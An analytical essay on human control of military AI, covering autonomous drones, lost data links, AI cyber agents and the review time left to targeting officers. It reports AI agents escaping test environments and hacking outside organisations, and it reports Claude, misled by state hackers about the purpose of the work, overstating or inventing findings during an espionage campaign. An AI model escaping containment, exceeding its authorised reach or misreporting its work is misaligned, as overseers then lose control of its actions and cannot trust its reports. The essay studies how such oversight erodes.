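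Ukraine may have gone further, and earlier. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, has described a single test near the town of Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says it took place in about mid-2024 with ten drones. They flew to the front, cut their own link and switched to a "Terminator" mode that let them attack any target they detected in a set area. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports his account that piloted drones went to look afterwards and found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded from this that the autonomous drones had killed them. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test, and a Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the key decisions.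 Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the country's widespread use of terminal guidance. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea.

CSIS judged that nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy, in which a drone would also plan its own route. The Zaporizhzhia drones don't clearly contradict this, since people supplied their destination and course. CSIS also found no sign that Russia had fielded the large swarms that its manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted since 2021, in which drones would exchange data and reassign tasks in flight. But President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

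### What commanders lose besides the veto

A pilot watching live video can notice things that nobody thought to list, such as a white flag, a child on a bicycle or soldiers from the pilot's own side. Without the video, the crew can't notice them, and the software will respond to them only if its developers prepared it to.

Being able to recall a drone lets commanders act on information its camera can't provide. Ten minutes after launch, they may learn that a ceasefire has begun, that friendly troops have entered the village or that somebody mistyped the coordinates. Even a drone with perfect vision couldn't detect this. If the link is dead, commanders can't stop the attack even though they know about the problem.

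Commanders may also lose the record of what happened. Small Wars Journal points out that an attack without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to check whether the attack was lawful or who was responsible. A drone that works as intended destroys its own computer on impact. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators could reconstruct so much partly because some drones failed to explode and because Russia hadn't encrypted their computers. The Ukrainians ended up with that evidence, and the Russian unit that launched the drones may have known less about the result than they did.

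An attack drone without a modem sends no data back, which also makes its software harder to improve. CSIS writes that Russia is learning from every engagement, but the drone's developers have to rely on another aircraft watching the strike, or on the reconnaissance version of the V2U, which lands by parachute, so they may never see some of the worst mistakes.

### How an approval goes out of date

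An approval is based on what the scene looked like when somebody last checked it. Suppose the scene around a target changes in some important way once every two hours on average, and that a change is equally likely at any moment. The chance of a change in any one minute is then about 1 in 120, so the chance of no change in the 30 minutes after a check is (119/120)^30, or about 78 percent. The exact formula for any length of time is e^(−t/T), where t is the time since the last check and T is the average time between changes.

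| Time since a person last checked | Chance that the scene is unchanged |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | 99.8% |
| 6 minutes | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 78% |
| 1 hour | 61% |
| 2 hours | 37% |

A drone flying at 100 km/h covers its last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so terminal guidance after a late lock-on adds very little risk that the scene will change before the strike. The same drone needs half an hour to reach a target 50 km away. If it loses contact just after launch, the scene will have changed by the time it arrives in about 22 of every 100 such attacks. To be 95 percent sure that the scene had not changed, a commander would have to let the approval expire after about six minutes. For a target whose surroundings change once a month, the same standard would allow about a day and a half.

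The two-hour figure is invented, and real conditions don't change at a steady rate. A school empties at a fixed hour and a market opens on certain days, so an approval given at 2:50 pm may be much less safe at 3:05 than the formula suggests. The target and its surroundings also change separately. For example, a family may take shelter one evening beside a bunker that has been there for years. Some changes, such as the launcher driving away, only make the attack pointless, but others make it unlawful.

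The attack itself can change the scene. The first explosion may send people running towards the next target or bring rescuers to the one just hit. An enemy who knows that drones will finish an attack without checking can also move a decoy, or civilians, into place. The formula also assumes that the approving officer was right about the scene at the start. If the officer relied on a satellite photograph that was already three days old, the formula should count time from when the satellite took it.

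### The comparison with mission command

Armies have long sent people where orders couldn't reach them. Under the doctrine of mission command, a commander tells subordinates the purpose and limits of an operation, then trusts them to act when they are out of contact. One might argue that a drone given an area, a time limit and a list of targets is in the same position as a lieutenant whose radio has failed.

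If a commander orders a lieutenant to destroy a rocket launcher in a village before dawn so that a convoy can pass safely, and the radio then fails, the lieutenant might arrive to find that the launcher has already burnt out, that a family is asleep in the next building, or that the convoy has taken another road. A lieutenant who knows the purpose of the order can call off the attack, wait, or send someone back for instructions. A target detector may return "launcher, 84%" in all three cases. It has no information about the convoy, so it can't detect that the reason for the attack has gone.

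The lieutenant may still make the wrong decision. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts and reports from snipers and a machine-gun team all suggested that an enemy was approaching, and Ramos authorised the troops to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. This happened even though Ramos had good communications, elite soldiers and air support. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped.

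This is awkward evidence for human judgement, since the person in charge accepted a wrong conclusion that a machine might also have reached from the same inputs. Ramos still argues that people should keep the decision in close ground combat, where a figure at a window might be hanging laundry or about to shoot. The response to the mistake is better evidence for keeping people in command. A panicked radio call reached Ramos, who immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. A drone out of contact can't receive such a call or account for the decision to a commander. Mission command also depends on a commander having trained with subordinates and knowing how they think, which is harder with software that changes at each update.

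Limits on area, time and target type can replace some of this judgement. If an area really contains no civilians, the weapon doesn't need to tell civilians from soldiers. A short time limit partly replaces a recall order, because the attack lapses unless it happens soon. Limits on target type work when the type is both distinctive and military. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little else to hit.

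These limits are hard to set near the front in Ukraine. Calibre Defence considers it very achievable for a drone to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because they look so unlike anything else. But both armies do much of their transport in civilian vehicles, which a drone could hardly identify as military without seeing uniformed soldiers get in. A commander who limits a drone to armour will miss most of that traffic, while one who adds vans must be sure that no civilian is driving one in the area. And limits protect people only if whoever sets them intends them to. If investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia drone, it had been trained to recognise the kind of storage tank found at petrol stations, so keeping to its target list did not protect the people there.

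Limits on area, time and target type cannot account for a soldier who is trying to surrender or an attack that no longer serves any purpose. A more capable model could perhaps compare a commander's stated intent with what the camera shows. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a small object-detection model that cannot make that comparison.

### The American rule on lost communications

The US Department of Defense used to have an explicit rule for this situation. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" they would not select and engage targets that an operator hadn't already selected. A drone that lost contact could still finish an approved attack.

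That sentence is missing from the current version, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update. The nearest provision requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". If its link is down, it can't obtain input, so it must stop. But this provision doesn't by itself require a drone that loses contact to abort if it can still keep to those limits.

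The change is probably smaller than it looks. A semi-autonomous weapon may still engage only what an operator has selected. A drone designed to choose new targets once the link drops has an autonomous mode. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023) points out that the 2023 text makes clear that weapons with such a mode need senior review unless an exemption applies. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, also concludes that any autonomous weapons the Pentagon fields must have limits on time and geography. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the department still lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, and that developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

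Another change in 2023 may matter more when the link fails. Some defensive weapons that fire at incoming missiles or aircraft are exempt from senior review because an operator supervises them and can stop them. The old directive required people to be at the same site, where they could shut the weapon down by hand. Scharre explains that the new one allows remote supervision over a network. If an enemy cuts that network while the weapon is active, the supervisor can no longer intervene, and the weapon operates without the human supervision that exempted it from review.

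## What happens to human command in cyberspace?

Operators in cyberspace are more likely to lose control because events are too fast and too numerous than because they lose contact with their systems, as a drone pilot might. Armed forces are therefore giving some of the work to AI agents, programs that choose their own steps toward a goal and use other software as tools.

### Why armed forces delegate here

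Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces an August 2026 US Army call to industry. The call says the Army's sensors generate so much data that analysts struggle to piece it together in time, and that the delay gives intruders an opportunity.

Suppose a network records a million events a day, ten of them hostile. Detection software that catches all ten and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless events would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, checking the alerts would occupy ten or eleven analysts all day, and 99 in every 100 alerts would be false. If the software instead disconnected every machine it flagged, it would disconnect about 100 healthy machines for every compromised one.

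The U.S. Army already uses an AI tool called NimbusAI to search data for threats. In the Army's *Speed as a weapon*, an officer says this lets soldiers concentrate on assessing the threats the tool finds. That saves a great deal of labour, but soldiers who work this way will rarely look at anything the tool has passed over.

Speed is the other reason. US Cyber Command asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. In its budget documents, the command says operators must respond to threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve". Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) describes an exercise in which executives from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies considered how AI agents could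 help fend off continuous attacks during an imaginary Indo-Pacific crisis.

### Whose network, and who decides

A military defending its own network can block traffic, repair software or isolate a machine by cutting its connections to everything else. The people who run the network normally do this under standing orders. The Lightning Press' *Cyberspace Operations*, a summary of American doctrine, stresses that commanders and their staff must know which actions their current order covers, because they may have to switch quickly from routine maintenance to active defence.

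A defensive response can also extend beyond the defender's own network, for example to disable a server that is sending the attack. That server is in somebody else's network, often in another country, so the standing orders for routine defence don't normally cover disabling it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on cyberspace operations cites a law that lets the Pentagon take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" against an active and continuing campaign of attacks on the United States.

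Offensive operations use force in or through cyberspace for a military purpose, and the United States authorises them much as it does physical attacks. The President can direct them. Barack Obama's 2012 directive reportedly required several agencies to approve any significant operation. Donald Trump replaced it in 2018 with a classified memorandum, which reportedly delegates some of this authority to the Secretary of Defense "for a particular mission", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on Cyber Command.

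American policy has since loosened further. In the national cyber strategy of March 2026, the government promises to use agents for both "network defense and disruption" (Kraprayoon and Ee, *When AI runs the operations*). General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, told senators that the strategy gives cyber forces "additional operational latitude" (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). A presidential memorandum on cybercrime now opens some operations to private companies, although they need the government's express written approval, according to a law firm's briefing, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, warns in *License to Hack* that agents make operations more likely to go beyond what the government approved.

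One approval can now cover far more activity. An officer who authorises a human team's mission can expect the team to come back with questions. An AI agent may take thousands of actions under the same authorisation, and the officer will know about them only if the agent's software reports them.

### What differs from physical combat

Unlike an artillery observer, who can see smoke where a shell has landed, a cyber operator depends entirely on instruments, which may be part of the damaged network. A server that has stopped working looks much the same remotely whether an enemy disabled it, an update failed or somebody unplugged it. If an intruder only copies files, the owner may not notice, because the originals are still there.

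Military and civilian systems also share cables, data centres and software. Rudd told senators that systems in one region often depend on others hundreds or thousands of miles away, and that foreign hackers frequently work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge. A defender who traces an attack to a machine may have found a hospital's server that the attacker is using. Disabling it would harm the hospital, and the attacker could move to another machine.

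NotPetya shows how far such effects can spread. In June 2017 this malicious software began destroying data on the computers of organisations that used a Ukrainian accounting program. Within hours it had moved through company networks into other countries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The software also hit the drug maker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The software displayed a ransom demand, so it first looked like the work of criminals, and the American and British governments didn't publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018.

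NotPetya involved no AI. It followed instructions that people had written in advance, and its creators had no known way to recall it after its release. Malware can therefore spread uncontrollably without AI. An AI agent might even be easier to contain if it could check whether it was still inside the intended network and stop when it wasn't, but it might also find a route out that its designers hadn't thought to forbid.

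### Agents in state cyber operations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of AI in a state operation. In September 2025 the company detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude model to break into networks and steal information. The group had misrepresented the purpose of the work to the model. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

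Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at up to several operations a second. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few points, such as before an intrusion began and before data left the victim's network. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours and the person for five to 20 minutes. In both, human review took about 3 to 5 percent of the time.

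These figures measure effort, and Anthropic inferred them from activity on its own service, so it may have missed work done elsewhere. They also don't show how much people still decided. Choosing which government agency to steal from matters more than indexing the files, even if the choice takes a person five minutes and the indexing takes software five hours. But the operators based their later decisions on Claude's reports, which were unreliable. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery.

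The operators therefore had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a lot since, so the obstacle is probably smaller now, but a commander can't assume that an agent's report of its own success is true. That matters more in cyberspace than on a battlefield, where a drone or a patrol can often check the result.

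Other states are also using AI. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told Congress in April 2026 that industry had found hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea using it in operations (Sutton, 2026, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*). She wants the United States to automate work in "lower risk areas" so that its specialists can concentrate on harder tasks.

US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington that April to build AI agents for jobs such as data engineer and network analyst. By August the command had 17 agent-based teams searching the Pentagon's networks for intruders every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said people still carried all responsibility for risk. In October he told a conference that none of the agents "have strayed",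 and that the command would gradually reduce their restrictions as they learned (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026).

Eubank describes all this work as human-in-the-loop. But Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that the agent teams check in with their human colleagues daily, and that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. A daily check-in adds little if a person has to approve each action, but if it is the main control, people are reviewing most actions afterwards. Eubank also said an agent could finish in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months, and it is hard to see how anyone could approve each step of work done at that pace.

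The Army has reason to be careful, because in the summer of 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. One of these agents, an OpenAI model, attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face. An Army official called the attack a "reality check" in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*.

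Army Cyber Command is also planning an offensive system code-named ECHOTRIBBLE. Documents that Biddle (2026) obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* describe agents that would navigate computer networks on their own and "neutralize" targets by deleting them or disabling them, temporarily or completely. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that such a mandate would be "incredibly dangerous", given the known ways these systems fail.

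Public records support much of this. According to *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), the centre running the project states on a public page that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". The Army chose one of 65 company proposals on 8 October. Its slides planned a prototype for around 23 November, but that date gives little indication of when soldiers might use the system, or with what limits.

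### When the defence makes the mistake

In its call for Project Griffin, the Army asks for software that can isolate machines automatically and tell real threats from false alarms. A hypothetical case shows what might happen if the software confused the two.

At 2:10 in the morning, an engineer installs an approved update on a server. The server begins contacting dozens of machines it doesn't normally contact, as the update requires. Because this behaviour resembles past intrusions, the defence software gives it a score of 92 percent. The threshold for automatic action is 90 percent, so a few seconds later the software isolates the server.

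That server supplies a brigade headquarters with the positions of its own units. The symbols on the headquarters' map stop moving, but no error message appears. An officer notices six minutes later, calls two other posts and finds that their maps have frozen too. The officer remembers an intelligence warning that the enemy would begin its next attack by disrupting communications.

The software has recorded its action correctly, but in a list at a distant cyber defence centre. The entry gives the server's number and the words "malicious activity contained" but doesn't mention the brigade. When the headquarters calls to ask whether it is under attack, the duty analyst finds the entry and reports hostile activity on the network. The commander now seems to have two pieces of evidence, a frozen map and an expert's confirmation, but the same false alarm produced both.

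The commander orders the headquarters to move, holds back a supply convoy and requests a cyberattack on the enemy unit thought to be responsible. These orders would all be sensible if the picture were right. At 3:00 the engineer realises what has happened, and someone reconnects the server in seconds. By then the headquarters is packed into lorries, and a battalion expecting fuel at dawn won't get it. If a higher command had already approved the cyberattack, the enemy would have been hit in retaliation for an attack that never happened, and its own automated systems might have responded. That danger is part of the wider problem of machine speed.

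A better design could interrupt this sequence of events at several points. The software could alert the brigade directly that it had isolated the server, or it could have a record of the engineer's scheduled update. Rudd says Cyber Command works with other commands to identify the systems their missions depend on. The defence software could require a phone call before isolating any system on such a list. But those are the systems an enemy would most like to reach, so the rule would slow the defence of the most valuable machines. An enemy might also try to provoke false alarms to make the defenders shut down their own network.

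### The defenders' reply

Defenders point out that waiting is also a decision, and may do more harm than acting. Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, says the service now responds to threats at "human speed" and needs to respond at "machine speed". An attacker's software running two operations a second would perform 1,200 during a ten-minute wait for approval.

Automatic isolation is worth the risk when an alert is likely enough to be genuine. Let p be the probability that the alert is genuine, W the damage that waiting for approval would allow if it is, and M the damage from isolating a healthy machine if it isn't. Acting at once is better on average when p × W is greater than (1 − p) × M, or equivalently, when p is greater than M / (M + W).

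Suppose that isolating a clerk's laptop by mistake loses two hours of work, while leaving a real intruder alone until someone approves the isolation loses 400. The software should then isolate the laptop whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 2/402, or about 0.5 percent. In the earlier example only about 1 percent of alerts were genuine, so isolating the laptop would be right even though about 99 of every 100 isolations would be mistakes. If isolating the brigade's server by mistake would lose the equivalent of 3,600 hours, the required probability rises to 90 percent.

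The defenders are therefore right about laptops. Their argument is weaker for the server, partly because a score of 92 percent isn't necessarily a 92 percent chance of an intrusion. An intruder could also do more harm on that server than on a laptop, which would lower the required probability again, so somebody has to estimate the harm from an intrusion and from acting on a false alarm before the alert arrives.

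The intruder's actual speed also matters. In the espionage campaign, the software could perform several operations a second, but stages of the work took hours and stopped for human approval. Sutton describes Chinese state hackers entering American infrastructure to prepare for a possible conflict and staying there even after discovery. A few minutes' delay would rarely matter against an intruder who plans to wait for months, but it could matter a great deal against software already destroying data, as Maersk found in 2017.

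### Reversibility and reach

Two questions help in deciding what to delegate: whether people can undo the action, and whose systems it can affect.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Whom can it affect? |
|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address for an hour | It lapses by itself | Users who need that address |
| Isolate one laptop | Yes, in seconds | One user |
| Isolate a shared server | Yes, but not decisions made during the outage | Every unit that relies on it |
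| Install a software repair | Usually, though other programs may stop working | Users of that software |
| Disable a machine in an outside network | Only while the defender still has access | The owner, and users the defender may not know about |
| Delete data from an enemy system | Only if the enemy has a copy | The enemy and anyone sharing the system |

The case for automatic action is good in the first two rows and gets weaker further down. If nobody can repair a mistake, M in the formula may have no clear upper limit, and the required probability approaches certainty. Reach adds to the uncertainty, because a defender can estimate how much an outage would harm its own units but may have no idea what depends on someone else's server.

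The Army's requirements for Project Griffin partly reflect the first question. They include adjustable confidence thresholds, an "undo" function, a complete record of actions and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at higher levels of response within seconds. The system's functions range from temporary blocks to software repairs. Harper (2026) reports in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that the project is still a small pilot, with two contractors and a combined value of $2.6 million. These features are therefore goals, with no public record of performance yet.

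An undo function also helps only if somebody notices the mistake. In the invented case, it took seconds to reconnect the server but 50 minutes to find out that the software had been wrong. Many actions that are harmless individually can also have a serious combined effect. If a faulty update made the defence software isolate 5,000 laptops at once, each isolation would be reversible, but an army might have no working headquarters until somebody had reversed them. Limiting how many machines the software may isolate in an hour would help, but it would also hold back the defence during a real attack on that scale.

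Offensive agents do worse on both questions. Temporarily disabling a target is easier to reverse than deleting it, but the attacker needs continued access to switch it back on. According to its public description, ECHOTRIBBLE must be able to work in "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An agent in such a system may be as hard to recall as a drone that has lost its radio link. If it also chooses its own route, its commanders can't know beforehand which systems it will touch.

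Commanders could set limits before releasing an agent, as they can for a drone, such as a list of permitted networks and a time after which it must shut itself down. In one respect this should be easier than on a battlefield, because software can often identify a machine more precisely than a camera can recognise a lorry. But the list would also need to be right about who uses each machine, and an enemy has a strong incentive to run military services on civilian machines.

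## When does the speed of AI outrun human judgement?

Isolating a computer within seconds is an extreme case. Most military decisions allow more time, and the amount of time determines what a person can contribute. A missile-defence crew has seconds, so it is limited by how fast it can react. An officer approving targets may have minutes for each one and is limited by how much they can review in that time. Leaders in an international crisis need hours or days to deliberate. A faster computer can fire an interceptor for the crew, but it won't give the officer longer to look at each target if it also supplies five times as many targets.

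### Seconds to react

In laboratory tests, people take about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. They take longer if they must work out what a signal means and choose a response, and drivers often need more than a second to brake for something unexpected.

A warship's crew can have less than two minutes to stop a low-flying missile. Suppose the ship's radar is 25 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The formula for radio range over flat ground, 4.1 × (√25 + √5), shows that the radar can't detect the missile until it is about 30 km away. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 100 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it takes about 33 seconds. The interceptor's flight takes up part of that time, and the crew has only the rest to notice the missile, rule out a friendly aircraft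 and fire.

Attackers can also send many weapons at once. Iran's Shahed drones cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, far less than a Patriot interceptor, and Iran could launch enough drones and missiles together to overwhelm a defence (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If 20 of the faster missiles appeared at the same moment and four operators shared them equally, each operator would have less than seven seconds per missile.

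Decades ago, armed forces began letting machines fire at threats too fast for human judgement. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems that the United States deployed in the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had activated that mode. The crew's task is then to judge when to activate it. This is easier to justify at sea, because an object flying towards a warship at 900 metres a second is rarely harmless. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns against assuming that the same approach will work in ground combat and cities, where software may meet conditions unlike its training data.

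Keeping people in charge of the decision to fire doesn't always make it safer. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide whether to fire after learning of a possible threat. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. They had plenty of time to react, but too little, under that stress, to resolve the contradiction between the computer's output and their own beliefs.

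### Minutes to review

For most targets there is no missile about to land, so the time available for each one depends mainly on the workload. If c reviewers are at work at any moment during a period T, and N cases arrive in that period, the average time for each case is

t = cT / N

Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers on duty around the clock, which gives it 10 × 1,440 = 14,400 minutes of review time a day. If the software nominates 1,000 targets a day, reviewers have an average of 14.4 minutes for each target, and this falls to 2.9 minutes if it nominates 5,000.

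Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). The Army gave a much lower figure for one recent deployment, telling congressional auditors that it had identified 55 targets a day with AI and could reach 5,000 with more advanced tools, according to Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*. Army leaders have also set artillery units a goal of making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, according to Probasco (2024) in *Building the Tech Coalition*.

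Adults typically read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute, which gives some idea of what these times allow.

| Targets a day | Time for each, with ten reviewers | Words one reviewer could read |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 4.4 hours | 63,000 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 3,500 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 690 |
| 24,000 (1,000 an hour) | 36 seconds | 144 |

A reviewer who spent the whole 2.9 minutes reading would have no time to look at a photograph, query a source or think. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the judgements involved, including choosing the target, deciding how much force to use and weighing the likely harm to civilians. The Army's hourly goal counts decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one, which makes it less alarming than it first appears. An officer can dismiss an obvious tractor in two seconds,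 but 36 seconds is very little time for approving an attack on a building.

The average can also hide a bottleneck. If only one of the ten reviewers is a lawyer and must clear every target, that lawyer has 86 seconds per target when there are 1,000 targets and 17 seconds when there are 5,000. Targets may also arrive unevenly. If half of the 1,000 arrive within four hours, the ten reviewers have 4.8 minutes for each.

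### The pace in Iran

NPR reported that the American and Israeli campaign hit a thousand targets in its first 24 hours, nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. That is one every 86 seconds. In the podcast *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment spoke of a target struck "every 70 seconds". That rate fits the opening better than the whole war, since 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes.

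The formula can't give the actual review time from these strike counts alone. Planners may have approved many of the first day's targets weeks or months earlier, when they had hours for each. But reviewers also had to examine the targets they rejected, so there could have been far more cases than strikes. The Pentagon hasn't published how many people reviewed targets, how long they took or how often they refused. The evidence is little better outside the United States, and accounts differ on review times for Israel's Lavender system.

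Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* answers critics by saying that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the final decision. That may well be true of every strike in Iran, but the reply doesn't cover how long these steps take, and a legal review can take an hour or ten seconds.

Congress has tried to find out more. On 16 September 2026, a House human rights body held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), mentions concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses thought human approval might not be enough to ensure control. The five listed witnesses came from human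 rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was unlikely to produce actual review times. In November, eight months after the war began, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) still listed questions that lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting.

People couldn't have followed the software's work step by step. Klonick cites a figure of about 20 billion tokens a day for the Pentagon's use of Maven during the war. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 130,000 people would need to read for eight hours a day to keep up. Much of that text was probably repeated input, and not all of it concerned targeting. Still, reviewers could check only the results and a small sample of the work that produced them.

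### Twenty people in place of 2,000

Staff cuts can also reduce review time. In exercises, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of the American time-critical targeting cell of 2003 with 20 people instead of 2,000. The exercises ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco based the account on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on watching one exercise in June 2023.

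It is impressive that 20 people could do this, but they did it on a practice range, with no families living beside the target, no enemy planting false evidence and no weeks of accumulated exhaustion. Kahn and colleagues credit Maven with making accurate targeting 100 times faster, whereas Probasco's hundredfold comparison is between numbers of staff.

Not all of the 2,000 people were reviewers, and many spent their days moving information between systems. If software takes over that work and the same number of people check targets, the time available to review each target needn't fall. It falls if the headquarters also cuts the number of checkers, or keeps them all but nominates far more targets. The Army hopes to do much more with the smaller staff, so there may be fewer checkers and more targets to check.

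### What people do with a backlog

If a proper review takes 20 minutes, ten reviewers working around the clock can complete 720 a day. If 1,000 targets arrive daily, 280 are waiting after the first day and 560 after the second. The commander can add reviewers, accept the delay or ask for fewer nominations. If the commander does none of these, the reviewers will probably find their own ways to keep up.

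Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, compare them to Lucy and Ethel in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that moves too fast and start hiding them in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees that no chocolates have gone past unwrapped and orders the belt to go faster. The War College dates the article September 2026, but its examples come from 2023 and 2024, so Hill and Gerras may well have written it before the war with Iran.

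Hill and Gerras expect officers to bundle decisions, approving a package of targets instead of judging each one. Bundling saves time only if officers examine each target less closely than they would if they judged it separately. An officer who spends 15 minutes on a package of 30 targets gives each an average of 30 seconds, yet the record shows 30 approvals by a person. Hill and Gerras regard this as human supervision of an automated process under another name.

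Officers may also defer to the software's ranking, checking the first few names carefully and accepting the rest. Targets far down the list then get the least scrutiny, so mistakes there are the least likely to be caught. GZERO Media recounts Manson's description of an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged the targets. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, can also produce this habit, even when there is plenty of time.

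Skipping checks is harder to notice when someone does it by changing a setting. Hill and Gerras describe officers lowering a decision's priority, switching from detailed reports to summaries, or letting the software handle more cases without approval. Any of these clears the queue, but a summary might leave out the one report that contradicted the others, and colleagues who don't know about the change will assume somebody read that report. Some checking may also be missing before a target reaches the officer. Feldstein doubts that anyone vets much of the raw intelligence that goes into these systems, because there is too much of it.

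Reviewers can handle the load better by spending less time on simple targets. Suppose 800 of the day's 1,000 targets are isolated radar sites that need only a minute each. That leaves 13,600 minutes for the 200 difficult targets, or 68 minutes each, compared with 14.4 if every target got an equal share. But somebody has to sort the targets correctly. If an old record lists a clinic as a barracks, it may be given a one-minute review, which is the least likely to reveal the mistake.

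Hill and Gerras conclude that keeping people in fast targeting processes will degrade both the processes and the decisions, and that armed forces will probably end up letting machines kill without human approval. Their account of the shortcuts people take is convincing, but their conclusion depends on who sets the pace. In missile defence the enemy does, whereas in an air campaign the attacker largely chooses how many targets to strike each day and can slow down. The exceptions are targets that will soon move or attack, and even then a commander can decide that striking an uncertain target isn't worth the risk.

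### The pressure to delegate

Commanders may hesitate to slow down if they think an opponent won't. A simple game shows why. Two rival armed forces, A and B, each choose whether to have people review attacks or to delegate the decision to software. If only one side delegates, it gains 3 points from being faster and the other side loses 3. Each side that delegates also adds a risk of accidental attack or escalation, so both sides lose 2 points for each side that delegates. In the table, A's result comes first.

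| | B reviews | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| A delegates | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

If A expects B to review, A scores 1 by delegating and 0 by reviewing. If A expects B to delegate, A scores −4 by delegating and −5 by reviewing. A therefore does better by delegating in either case, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both delegate and score −4, although both would score 0 if both reviewed.

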